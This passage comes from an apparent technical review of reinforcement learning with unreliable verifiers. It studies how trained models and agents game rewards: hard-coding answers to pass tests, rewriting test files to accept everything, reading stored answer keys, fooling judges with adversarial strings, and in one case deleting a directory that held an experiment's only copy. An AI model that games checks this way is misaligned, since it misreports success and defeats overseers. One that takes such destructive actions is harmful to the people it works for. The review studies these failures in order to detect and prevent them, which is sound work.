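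Leakiness predicted which tasks would produce the most false rewards during training. The Spearman correlation between a task's leakiness and the share of its rewarded programs that failed the generated tests was 0.80 for the Qwen model (0.79 after controlling for task difficulty), 0.81 for the DeepSeek model and 0.70 for the Llama model. On the 77 training tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of the Qwen model's rewarded programs failed the generated tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173 tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of these false rewards.

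The audit ranks tasks better than it measures their error rates. In each model family, one task looked clean, but more than half of its rewards later went to programs that failed the generated tests. The untrained models rarely solved these tasks, so each score was based on one to four passing programs. Finding no false positives among four programs is compatible with a true rate as high as 60%. The audit also misses rare tricks that training could make common. A trick used in 1% of attempts has only a 15% chance of appearing in 16 samples.

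An attacking model can look for such tricks. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Pro V2. The benchmark's maintainers had already spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of the original 731 tasks, but the model still found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of the 100. One of these patches contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

Rajan also tested graders of scientific tasks with a method that uses no model. The method damages the reference solution's outputs in known ways, such as rescaling numbers or deleting values, and checks whether the grader still accepts them. Of 40 graders, five accepted clearly wrong outputs. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks when all the locations were missing. The attacking models had not broken any of these five.

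### Repairing the tests

A useful repair test has to accept the reference solution and reject the known wrong one. For the February bug, checking the number of days in February 2028 works because the reference solution applies the leap-year rule and returns 29, while the wrong one is hard-coded for 2024 and returns 28.

Rajan built a loop in which a language model writes tests of this kind. The loop runs each new test on the reference solution and discards the test if the reference fails. A judging model then decides whether the test would block the wrong patch. An earlier version of the paper reported that the loop had repaired 9 of 11 hackable tasks for $3.60, and Gupta and Joshi repeat that figure. The current version corrects the count of nine, which was based on the judging model's decisions. Three of the 11 tasks had never been hackable, because only the real fix had passed. For the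 other eight, Rajan ran the tests on both the reference solution and the wrong patches.

| Version of the loop | Repaired, according to the judge | Repaired, according to the test runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps tests that reject the reference | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 | $5.57 |
| Discards tests that reject the reference | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | $3.60 |

The second row may understate what the loop can do. The program looked up each wrong patch by its position in a results file that a later run had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 patches it tried to block were not the ones Rajan had verified. The judge was unreliable even apart from this error. Across four versions of the loop, it reported 92 times that a test blocked a patch. Of the 61 reports that could be checked by running the tests, only 31 were right.

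The loop works much better when both questions are decided by running tests. Rajan's reviewing models found 324 wrong fixes in the data used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, and the loop produced a verified test for 290 of them. A $2.51 audit sampled 384 rewarded attempts from Open-SWE-Traces, an NVIDIA data set. Models judged nine of the patches wrong, and all nine now fail a verified test.

Even a verified test catches only the mistake it was written for. The February 2028 test would accept a function that treats every fourth year as a leap year, even though 2100 is not one. A test that accepts the reference solution can still reject other correct solutions.

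### Checking the final state

The checker should examine the files or database that an agent leaves behind instead of the agent's statement that it has finished. How it examines them also matters. In one task from the coding benchmark DeepSWE, a program was supposed to encode an index and decode it later. An attacker's version kept the index in its own memory, so decoding worked only in the process that had done the encoding. This version passes a test that encodes and decodes in the same process but fails one that decodes in a new process.

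Saving an agent's actions lets the final state be checked again later. Rajan replayed the actions from 142 passing attempts on Terminal-Bench 2 and compared the resulting states with the reference solution's behaviour. Four attempts (2.8%) were wrong. In one, the agent had written a random sampler that failed on skewed distributions, and the original test missed this because it used only the standard normal distribution. Rajan mostly chose tasks with tests that checked little, so the 2.8% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark.

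Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which hardening the graders of tool-using agents cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. The main drawback is the engineering work needed to protect each environment separately. A final-state check also misses skipped procedures and false claims about the work.

### Appeals of rejected answers

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so a trainer can send only the rejected answers to a second verifier. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, doing this with TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. Cai and colleagues also used TinyV but found no consistent gain. The average score over six mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 to 1.8 points for three models and rose by 0.4 points for a fourth.

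Appeals can do harm because most rejected answers to hard questions are wrong. Suppose the first verifier rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. Suppose also that the second verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers it sees and 5% of the wrong ones, which are invented rates. The table shows how appeals would change the results of 1,000 attempts.

| Share of attempts that are correct | Correct answers recovered | Wrong answers newly accepted |
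|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 45 |
| 80% | 101 | 10 |

For the weaker policy, appeals raise the share of recorded successes that are false from zero to 31%. The policy can also exploit any tricks that fool the second verifier. Developers therefore need to know the second verifier's false-positive rate, but the study that reported the gains with TinyV does not give it.

### Correcting the gradient

If the error rates are known, a trainer can leave the verifier alone and adjust the update. With random errors, the average recorded outcome is ρ₊ + J r*. Solving for the true outcome gives the *backward correction*:

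$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r-\rho_+}{J}$$

Suppose the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, so J is 0.7. A recorded success then counts as 1.29 and a recorded failure as −0.14. For a correct answer, the average is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. For a wrong answer, it is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. The correction is right on average, but it requires knowing both error rates, and dividing by a small J amplifies the noise.

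The *forward correction* requires only the false-negative rate. It replaces the advantage with a weight of ρ₋ for a recorded success and ρ₋ − 1 for a recorded failure. The average weights are

$$\mathbb{E}[w\mid r^*=1] = (1-\rho_-)\rho_- + \rho_-(\rho_- - 1) = 0$$

$$\mathbb{E}[w\mid r^*=0] = \rho_+\rho_- + (1-\rho_+)(\rho_- - 1) = -J$$

On average, this penalizes wrong answers and neither rewards nor penalizes correct ones. Because answer probabilities add to one, the expected update equals J times the true gradient. Cai and colleagues estimate ρ₋ during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to TinyV.

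GRPO's normalisation would cancel a backward correction applied to the outcomes beforehand. Subtracting the group mean removes the shift by ρ₊, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1/J. Cai and colleagues therefore skip this normalisation and use the corrected values directly in the update.

In theory, if errors are random at the same rates on every task, plain REINFORCE on the uncorrected outcomes already updates the model in the right direction, and the corrections affect only the noise and the step size. The forward weight is the recorded outcome minus the constant 1 − ρ₋, which acts as a baseline. The backward correction also subtracts a constant, then multiplies the result by 1/J. Egashira and colleagues likewise describe Cai and colleagues' method as effectively a change in learning rate. A correction does more if J varies between tasks, because dividing by each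 task's own J restores the weight of tasks with poor verifiers.

Cai and colleagues nevertheless found gains with a real rule-based checker. The table gives average scores over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Checker alone | With appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
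| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The corrections helped much more with artificial errors that depended on the answer's format. The smallest Qwen model scored 17.6 without a correction, 31.2 with the backward one and 31.9 with the forward one.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates the error rates of existing reward models from data and reports gains of up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. But a Llama-3.2-1B model trained with the correction on artificially noisy rewards outperformed the same model trained on accurate rewards. Removing the effect of wrong outcomes can't explain that result, so part of the benefit probably comes from other changes to the update. Cai and colleagues' main comparisons also don't separate the effect of the correction from the effect of removing GRPO's normalisation.

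### Errors that follow the model's own mistakes

Both corrections assume that the checker's chance of error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Suppose a stored reference answer is wrong and matches a mistake that the policy often makes. The checker then accepts the mistake every time and rejects every correct answer. A correction that uses only the recorded outcome can replace 0 and 1 with other numbers, but the mistake still gets the higher one. For the same reason, the hard-coded answer to the February bug still scores higher than a real fix that was rejected.

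Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B by replacing half of the reference answers with the model's own wrong ones. The forward correction and four other modified training methods did no better than ordinary GRPO, and all of them scored over 3% lower on MATH-500 than training on correct references. Gupta and Joshi note that the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

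Correcting the references did help. Zhu and Kang took 600 tasks from BIRD, a set of questions that a model must translate into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. One author proposed the corrections and a second checked them. Across five models, training on the original tasks gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. People had to examine every task, which becomes expensive for large data sets.

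Zhu and Kang also found errors in an earlier data set whose reference answers were all supposed to be wrong. Researchers had used it to argue that reinforcement learning works almost as well with wrong references as with correct ones. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, and then a rule-based checker and a GPT-5 judge compared these with the references. At least 16% of the references were correct.

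### Occasional trusted checks

A fully reliable check may require too many resources to run on every attempt. In arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional use would be enough. When the faulty verifier's errors made learning plateau, using the true verifier in one of every ten updates meant that learning was only delayed. But when the errors caused collapse, the same schedule only slowed it, and preventing it required the true verifier in every second update.

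Even then, the policy usually kept producing the text that triggered the false positives. It learned to combine that text with correct reasoning, which satisfied both verifiers. The faulty verifier then gave every attempt in a group the same passing score, so the policy learned only from the updates that used the true verifier. A developer who stopped using the true verifier at that point would have no useful signal left.

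Trusted checks can also support training in which the model's majority answer serves as the reference. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the developers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. In another, the majority answer counted only if it passed a proof check in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when it trained on the true answers.

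A proof check confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem, so the translation into Lean can also introduce errors. Gupta and Joshi report that 84.5% of the answers accepted by a pipeline of this kind were correct.

### Hardening a judge

When the verifier is a language model, developers can train it to resist known tricks. In work that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers searched for short strings that made a judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. During later GRPO training, the average number of false positives across ten runs fell from 655 to 42. False positives from the original judge had caused eight training collapses on two data sets, none of which occurred with the fine-tuned judge.

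But when the researchers searched again, they found new strings that fooled the hardened judges in 8.75% to 31% of cases. They tested only one pairing of policy and judge, and a different policy might learn other ways to fool the judge. Another group trained a judge on response openings labelled as incorrect, which cut the false positives caused by stock openings to 0.1%, but they did not test the judge in reinforcement learning.

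Developers can also limit what a judge is allowed to decide. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of experience with systems that repeatedly rewrite an agent's prompt to raise its score. These systems leave the model's parameters unchanged, but their developers also have to decide which results to trust.

In one early run, the optimiser replaced a judge's whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving ratings, so the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5. The default happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's own scores, with an average error of 0.92 instead of 0.96, so the system kept the broken prompt. In another case, agents passed every test by reading stored answer keys, although their true success rate was 68%.

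Wahi's later design, PROCTOR, divides the work so that no component can both propose and apply a change. One model diagnoses failures, a second proposes an edit and a third reviews it, but none of them has any tools. A separate coordinator runs the tests. If M(p) is 1 when edit p passes a set of fixed mechanical checks and T(p) is 1 when the reviewing model approves it, the system applies the edit only if

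$$M(p)\cdot T(p) = 1$$

and keeps it only if the success rate on the training cases does not fall. The reviewing model can therefore reject an edit that passed the mechanical checks, but can't approve one that failed them.

PROCTOR also isolates the agent from the answer files and tests each version on held-out cases. The tests include *canary cases*, which an agent cannot pass legitimately, so a perfect score suggests cheating.

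Wahi's evidence comes from failures in production, with no controlled comparison of the safeguards. The test suites had 9 to 100 cases, so one case could change a score by up to 11 points. Even so, the mechanical checks address a weakness in Rajan's repair loop, where the judge approved tests that running them once would have ruled out.

### Why earlier accuracy measurements can mislead

Li found that judges accept more failed patches from more capable agents, so a judge's error rate can rise during training. Gupta and Joshi cite another judge that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. In training with medical rubrics, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% with a weak judge but showed no such trend with a strong one.

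A verifier's accuracy on a fixed test set gives a rough indication of how useful it will be in training. In one comparison, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But replacing a rule-based checker with a far more accurate verifier raised the policy's score by only 0.8 points. The policy also exploited a process reward model during training, even though that model had resisted attacks beforehand.

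Zhang's leakiness scores stayed about as predictive for the small Qwen model throughout training, with a correlation of 0.77 early and 0.76 late, but such scores may become outdated sooner for stronger agents. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, which requires trusted labels for a sample each time. With 200 labelled failures, an estimated false-positive rate of 5% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

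### What a record should hold

Developers who discover that a verifier is faulty can correct its old outcomes only if they kept enough evidence. A usable record would include the agent's actions, the final state or patch, the test output, the reference answer or tests that the verifier used, and the verifier's name, version and settings. This list is a recommendation, and no experiment described here compares training with and without such records. Gupta and Joshi recommend that published studies report the verifier's identity, version and settings and release its verdicts.

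Rajan's audits show why detailed records matter. On R2E-Gym, a software-repair training set, attacks passed the tests on four of 16 usable tasks. But the run had stored only excerpts of the attack files, so Rajan could not tell whether two of these tasks were really hackable. On Terminal-Bench 2, by contrast, complete action logs let Rajan rebuild the final states and find the four wrong passes. A unique identifier for each patch would have prevented the mix-up in the repair loop.

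The record should also distinguish "unknown" from "failed". In the repair experiments, 31 of the judge's 92 claims could not be settled by running tests, for example because a test could not be inserted or a patch did not apply. Recording these cases as failures would have treated software problems as evidence about the tests.

On the February bug, attempt 2 made the correct edit but failed because the machine was busy. If the record marked its outcome as unknown and GRPO left it out, the group would have two successes, each with an advantage of +0.71, and one failure, with an advantage of −1.41. Training would no longer penalise the correct edit, but it would still reward the hard-coded answer.

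If a trainer leaves out unknown outcomes, an agent that can crash the tests could escape the penalty for failing, and hard tasks that often time out would count less in training. The trainer should rerun the check where possible and record whether the agent or the infrastructure caused the problem. When a better verifier becomes available, the trainer can use it to recheck the stored final states and then recompute the advantages of the whole group, since each advantage depends on every outcome in the group.

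## What goes wrong when credit, weight and truth are confused?

Training computes both the trajectory weight and the step credit from the recorded outcome, then multiplies them, so each action gets a single number. A developer who sees only that number, or the behaviour it produces, can easily fix the wrong part. This section separates six confusions because each needs a different remedy.

### Precise credit for a false success

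In attempt 3 at the February bug, the agent returns 29 whenever the year is 2024, and the tests pass. Uniform credit rewards all five steps. A perfect method of step credit would reward only step 4, because that hard-coded edit made the tests pass. The method would correctly identify the cause of the recorded outcome, but the policy would learn to hard-code sooner than it would under uniform credit.

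The invented figures for step 4 show how much sooner. The table gives the exact advantage of each edit, assuming the other four steps don't affect the result.

| Edit in step 4 | How often the policy writes it | Advantage from recorded outcomes | Advantage from true outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fix | 30% | +0.36 | +0.70 |
| Hard-coded answer | 20% | +0.56 | −0.30 |
| Wrong edit | 50% | −0.44 | −0.30 |

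On average, exact credit pushes each edit as strongly as uniform credit does, but with much less noise. The squared credit, summed over steps and averaged over attempts, is a rough measure of this noise. It is 1.23 with uniform credit and 0.20 with exact credit, so exact credit needs about a sixth as many attempts for an equally reliable update. With 64-step attempts, it would need about an eightieth as many. The saving is the same for learning the hard-coded answer as for learning the real fix.

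Replaying the step would not expose the problem, because the same tests would score the replays. A judge that detects hard-coding helps only if its verdict can outweigh the outcome, and TRIAGE's penalty is too small for that. The remedy is a better test, because with true outcomes the same credit method would penalise the hard-coded edit and leave the other steps alone.

Sometimes the tests check the task correctly but miss damage elsewhere. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs on software repair, terminal tasks and data analysis. In one run, the agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find. The benchmark scored the run as solved, but the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment. If the agent needed the extra space to finish, accurate step credit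 would reward the deletion in particular.

### Rare successes that are mostly false

Suppose an agent solves 1% of its tasks, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct attempts and 5% of failed ones. In 10,000 attempts, the verifier accepts 90 of the 100 real successes and 495 of the 9,900 failures. Only about 15% of the recorded successes are real, even though the verifier has a high J of 0.85 (0.90 − 0.05).

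GRPO gives a success a larger advantage when successes are rarer in its group, so these doubtful records count the most in training. The table shows the same verifier applied to tasks of different difficulty, with large groups.

| True success rate | Recorded successes that are real | GRPO advantage of a recorded success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | +4.0 |
| 10% | 67% | +2.5 |
| 50% | 95% | +1.1 |
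| 90% | 99% | +0.5 |

In groups of eight, the advantage can't exceed +2.65, which a success gets when it is the only one recorded in its group. At a true success rate of 1%, about 80% of the mixed groups contain exactly one recorded success. Without the division by the standard deviation, a lone success still counts 1.75 times as much as a success in an evenly split group, down from 2.65 times. The history-aware weighting of Yang and colleagues would raise the weight of a lone success further, whether or not the success was real.

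A correct attempt is still 18 times as likely as a failed one to earn the reward, so training improves the agent, though slowly, unless many of the failed attempts that earn the reward use the same trick.

Changing the weights cannot separate real rare successes from false ones, but checking them again takes little work because there are few of them. In the example, a second verifier would have to examine only 585 of the 10,000 attempts. If it had the same error rates as the first and erred independently, it would leave 81 real successes and about 25 false ones, raising the share of real successes to 77%. Independent errors are hard to achieve, however, because a hard-coded answer that passes one test suite may well pass another.

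### Steps that look good because the attempt succeeded

Labelling steps by what happens afterwards can mark wrong steps as good and correct steps as bad. Math-Shepherd's rule counts a step as good if at least one continuation from it succeeds. Suppose a step contains an error that the model corrects in 30% of continuations. With eight continuations, the rule calls the step good 94% of the time. If a correct step leads to success in only 5% of continuations because the rest of the problem is hard, the rule calls it bad 66% of the time.

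Xie, Xu and colleagues measured the effect on mathematics problems in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026). They labelled about a million steps with this rule and trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on the labels. In one solution, the model gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treated 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. In another, it gave 40.3 to a correct conversion from base 3.

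Xie and colleagues corrected the labels in two stages. First, a language model read each successful continuation and checked whether it explicitly revised the step. If it did, the continuation no longer counted in the step's favour. They then trained a scorer on the new labels, replaced labels that differed strongly from its predictions, and repeated the training. The table shows the results on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions, and for choosing the best of eight solutions from a 14-billion-parameter model.

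| Labels used to train the scorer | Average F1 on ProcessBench | Accuracy of the chosen solution |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 30.4 | 71.5 |
| After removing self-corrected successes | 44.3 | 74.7 |
| After repeated relabelling | 57.4 | 75.9 |

The corrected scorer is much better at recognising wrong steps, but it chooses among solutions no better than a majority vote over the eight answers, which reached 75.8. Xie and colleagues did not use the scorer in reinforcement learning, so its effect on a policy is unknown.

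They regard it as a flaw that the sampled labels depend on the model that continues the solution, since the correctness of a step does not. For step credit, though, this dependence is appropriate. An action's advantage depends on what the current policy does next, and a slip that the policy always repairs does little to reduce its chance of success. It is a mistake to read such a label as a judgement of correctness. The rule that one success in eight is enough also makes the label a poor measure of value, because a step that leads to success 60% of the time nearly always gets the same label as one that always does.

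The same confusion would affect agents. Rahman and colleagues report that 30.5% of the runs in which people found a mistake still solved the task. Labelling steps by the outcome would mark the first mistake in each of those runs as good. It would also reward wasted steps, as in the ALFWorld attempt where the agent wandered before it opened the right cabinet.

Reading the transcript is not yet a reliable substitute. The best of six general-purpose judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, found the first mistake in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of terminal runs. Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model that Rahman and colleagues trained on the human labels, did better. Using it to choose among an agent's finished runs raised success on Terminal-Bench from 81.8% to 90.2%, but Rahman and colleagues did not train an agent with its scores.

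### Step scores used as the outcome

A developer may also make the opposite substitution and combine the step scores into a single reward for the whole attempt, so that the scorer determines what counts as success. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) tested this by multiplying a process reward model's scores for all the steps of a solution and training on the product. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way scored 31.16% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The same model scored 71.11% when trained with GRPO on checked answers. These are the final scores of two separate runs, although Gupta and Joshi describe them as a fall from 71.11 to 31.16.

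The product kept rising during training while the share of correct answers hardly changed. Wrong solutions with high scores tended to be long, with many steps and repeated stock words. The problem was much smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 92.00% with the product and 92.33% with checked answers. That run trained only a small set of added parameters, which may have limited how far the policy could drift.

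VeriGate, their own method, lets the checked answers decide whenever they can. If a group contains both successes and failures, training uses the ordinary GRPO advantage. If every attempt fails, it uses the step scores instead. With $r_{i,k}$ as the score of step k in solution i, and $S_i$ as the number of steps, the credit of step j is

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma(c)}, \qquad c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

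where the mean and standard deviation cover all the steps in the group. Each step is thus credited with its own score and those of the steps that follow it. The table compares versions of the method for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, in per cent.

| Training signal | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked answers only (GRPO) | 71.11 | 39.80 | 15.10 |
| Product of step scores | 31.16 | 14.20 | 3.61 |
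| Product, only when all attempts fail | 71.00 | 39.60 | 25.30 |
| Credit for each step, in every group | 67.70 | 34.00 | 7.23 |
| Credit for each step, only when all attempts fail (VeriGate) | 72.10 | 41.60 | 27.71 |

Restricting the scorer to groups of failures prevents the collapse, even when training still uses the product. VeriGate's step credit adds little further benefit. The headline gain of about 20% is the average of the relative improvements on six benchmarks, and most of it comes from AMC, a set of competition problems. The plain average score rises from 24.8% to 27.8%.

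The restriction also has weaknesses. It uses the scorer on the hardest questions, where Agrawal and colleagues found its scores agreed least with correctness. On one hard data set, 82.9% of questions initially produced only failures, so the scorer would supply most of the training signal there. The method also relies on the verifier to decide which groups need the scorer. With the February bug, the false success in attempt 3 makes the group look mixed, so VeriGate would not use the step scores that might reveal the hard-coding.

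The formula still leaves some incentive to exploit the scorer. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all the summed credits $c_{i,j}$ changes nothing, but a style that adds 0.1 to every step score raises the summed credits by different amounts. In an eight-step solution, the first step gains 0.8 and the last gains 0.1. Longer solutions can therefore earn more credit without being better.

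Step scores can dominate training even when the reward still includes the outcome. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to edit film trailers. One version added a judge's score for each turn to the GRPO advantage, with a fixed weight of 0.5. The agent first learned to inspect its material more carefully. Later it reasoned at excessive length and repeated tool calls, and its step scores rose while its outcome scores fell. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 kept the early benefit and avoided the decline.

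*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a model trained to write critiques learned to repeat the same critique. This raised its process reward but lowered its outcome reward.

### Filtering taken for verification

When self-improving training keeps only the attempts that pass a check, repeating the same check every round can steadily favour whatever it accepts most reliably, without adding further evidence.

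Suppose a policy solves a task honestly in 30% of attempts, exploits the verifier in 2% and fails visibly in the rest. The verifier accepts 90% of honest successes, all exploits and no visible failures. If each new policy perfectly imitates the accepted attempts, the ratio of honest successes to exploits after n rounds is

$$\frac{h_n}{e_n} \;=\; \frac{0.30}{0.02}\times 0.9^{\,n} \;=\; 15\times 0.9^{\,n}$$

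This falls below 1 in round 26.

| Rounds of filtering | Recorded success | True success | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 30% | 2% |
| 1 | 91% | 93% | 7% |
| 10 | 92% | 84% | 16% |
| 26 | 95% | 49% | 51% |
| 40 | 98% | 18% | 82% |

The first round helps a lot because it removes the visible failures. After that, recorded success keeps rising while true success falls. This decline is hard to predict from the verifier's initial error rates, since it accepts only 3% of unsuccessful attempts and J is 0.87. The outcome depends on whether the verifier accepts exploits more often than honest successes. Exploits would stay at about 6% if it accepted 90% of both, and would soon disappear if it accepted only half of the exploits. Real training does not imitate perfectly, so the number of rounds is only illustrative.

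A single round of filtering can also prepare a model to cheat later. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found this in two of the six models they fine-tuned on solutions of which 1.2% contained cheating. In their task, a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can change both its solution file and the file containing the test. The recorded outcome is whether the test passes, while the true outcome is whether the arithmetic solves the original problem, which a program can check exactly.

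Researchers collected about 16,000 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Fewer than 200 of these had passed by cheating. After reinforcement learning, two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, cheated heavily. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 96.3% of its attempts, almost always by making the test file accept everything. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated, so the same data affect models differently.

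A control run shows that the few false successes mattered. When Khalifa and colleagues removed them from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero and the true success rate reached about 78%, although the test was as easy to exploit as before. In three smaller models, they varied the share of cheating solutions while keeping the data set at 2,000 examples. Cheating appeared later with a 5% share than with 10% or 20%, a difference that the size of the data set can't explain.

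The cheating also carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B saw only some of the tests, and a monitoring model classified 38% of Qwen's passing solutions as cheating, up from 3% before any of this training. These solutions hard-coded answers to the visible tests instead of rewriting a test file.

Filtering on the true outcome needs a trusted check only once, before training. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) tests another remedy on the same task, using demonstrations, 10% of which contained cheating. Training on the test result alone quickly led to cheating. Adding a learned reward for resembling the demonstrations kept cheating low and brought accuracy close to that achieved by training on the true outcome. This remedy can work only if most of the demonstrations are honest.

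### More training taken for better credit

A method that adds step credit often also changes how much the model trains. In the first ALFWorld iteration of the DM-PRM experiments, GRPO could learn from at most seven of the 16 groups, while a judge's scores produced updates from all of them, so even randomly placed credit would have changed the model more than GRPO did. The number of updates also differed between methods in the replay audit.

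VeriGate's results partly separate the effect of step credit from the effect of learning from groups of failures. On AMC, using the product of step scores only for groups of failures raised accuracy by 10.2 points over GRPO. That version gives every step of a solution the same credit, so the gain must come from learning in groups that GRPO ignores. Assigning credit to individual steps added another 2.4 points, which is two questions if the test has 83, as seems likely from the scores. On MATH-500, the entire 1.8-point gain came only with step credit. These gains of 2.4 and 1.8 points are too small to settle how much the placement of credit contributes.

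In the trailer experiments, all methods made 50 updates from the same starting model. The number of updates therefore can't explain their differences, but the updates could still differ in size. For example, if step scores and outcomes are unrelated, adding standardised step scores with a weight of 0.5 raises the average squared advantage from 1 to 1.25.

Those experiments also show that a denser signal is not always better. Zhao and colleagues tried a method that gives every token its own target, taken from a frozen copy of the model that is given extra information. The model scored 0.284 overall before training. After training, it scored 0.277 when the frozen copy was given reference answers and 0.044 when it was given suggestions for each turn. GRPO, which uses one outcome per attempt, reached 0.413.

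### When one combined signal is enough

Developers can sometimes train a good policy without separating credit, weight and truth. If the verifier is accurate, uniform credit pushes the policy in the right direction on average, and a single outcome can serve all three purposes. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof by Sullivan and Koller that GRPO with outcomes alone already contains an implicit process reward. Intuitively, when several attempts share a step, training adds up their advantages on that step, so it reinforces the step if most of those attempts do well.

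The trailer experiments partly support this view. On three kinds of task averaging 30 to 40 turns, GRPO with outcome rewards alone did about as well as the best finer-grained method, which scored at most 10.4% higher in relative terms. On the longest tasks, which averaged more than 60 turns, adding step scores and then phasing them out raised the score from 0.201 to 0.293.

Length may not be the only reason for this difference. A program scored two of the three shorter kinds of task by comparing the result with the real trailer, while a language model alone scored the longest kind. The longest kind also had only 26 test tasks, from six films. Zhao and colleagues used different models to judge steps and outcomes, but both were Gemini models and may share preferences.

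A combined signal is therefore a reasonable starting point when tasks are short, success is not too rare and the agent can't alter the verifier. But it makes failures harder to diagnose, and it becomes risky when training repeats for many rounds, because a small difference in what the verifier accepts can compound, as in the filtering example.

### Telling the faults apart

The most direct test is to change one part of the update at a time and score every resulting policy with a verifier that was not used in training.

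| Part to change | What to keep the same | Result that reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the recorded outcomes with trusted ones | Rules for credit and weights | True success rises, so false outcomes were doing harm |
| Shuffle the credit among the steps of each attempt | Outcomes, weights, and the number and size of updates | True success does not fall, so the placement of credit was not helping |
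| Remove a divisor, such as the group's standard deviation or the attempt's length | Outcomes, rule for credit, and average size of updates | Success shifts between hard and easy tasks, or between long and short ones |

Experiments that change only the outcomes or only the credit can miss an interaction between the two. Exact credit helps the policy learn the real fix when the verifier's outcomes are correct, but it speeds up hard-coding when they are wrong. A developer should compare uniform and step credit under both the ordinary verifier and a trusted one, in four sets of runs. If step credit raises true success only with the trusted verifier, the developer should repair the tests before changing how credit is assigned.

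Changing one part of a scorer while keeping the rest fixed can identify the source of a fault. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares a process reward model trained on labelled steps with one trained without such labels. Policies exploited both models, but they exploited the labelled one sooner and more crudely. To find out why, the researchers repeated the labelled model's training procedure using labels that the other model had learned. The crude exploitation disappeared, which suggests that the original labels had caused it, not the training procedure.

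An independent score can reveal problems even without new training runs. Agrawal and colleagues scored the solutions of two trained policies with both the process reward model used in training and another, Math-Shepherd.

| Training signal | Scorer used in training | Math-Shepherd | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

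The policy trained on the product scored far higher with its own scorer and far lower with the other. This is strong evidence that it had learned what the first scorer rates highly, but not that VeriGate's solutions were more useful, because both policies answered equally few questions correctly.

The comparison also has to run long enough for exploitation to appear. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers planted eight biases in a judging model. Policies took between 68 and 478 updates to exploit six of them and never exploited the other two. A test of 50 updates would have shown no exploitation at all.

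A second judging model may not be independent of the first. In another study from the survey, policies trained against judges that reasoned before answering also learned to fool the stronger judge meant to measure their true quality. *Countdown-Code* avoids this problem because a program can check the arithmetic exactly. For tasks without such a check, people need to examine a sample of attempts, including some that both verifiers accept, because the verifiers won't disagree when they make the same error.
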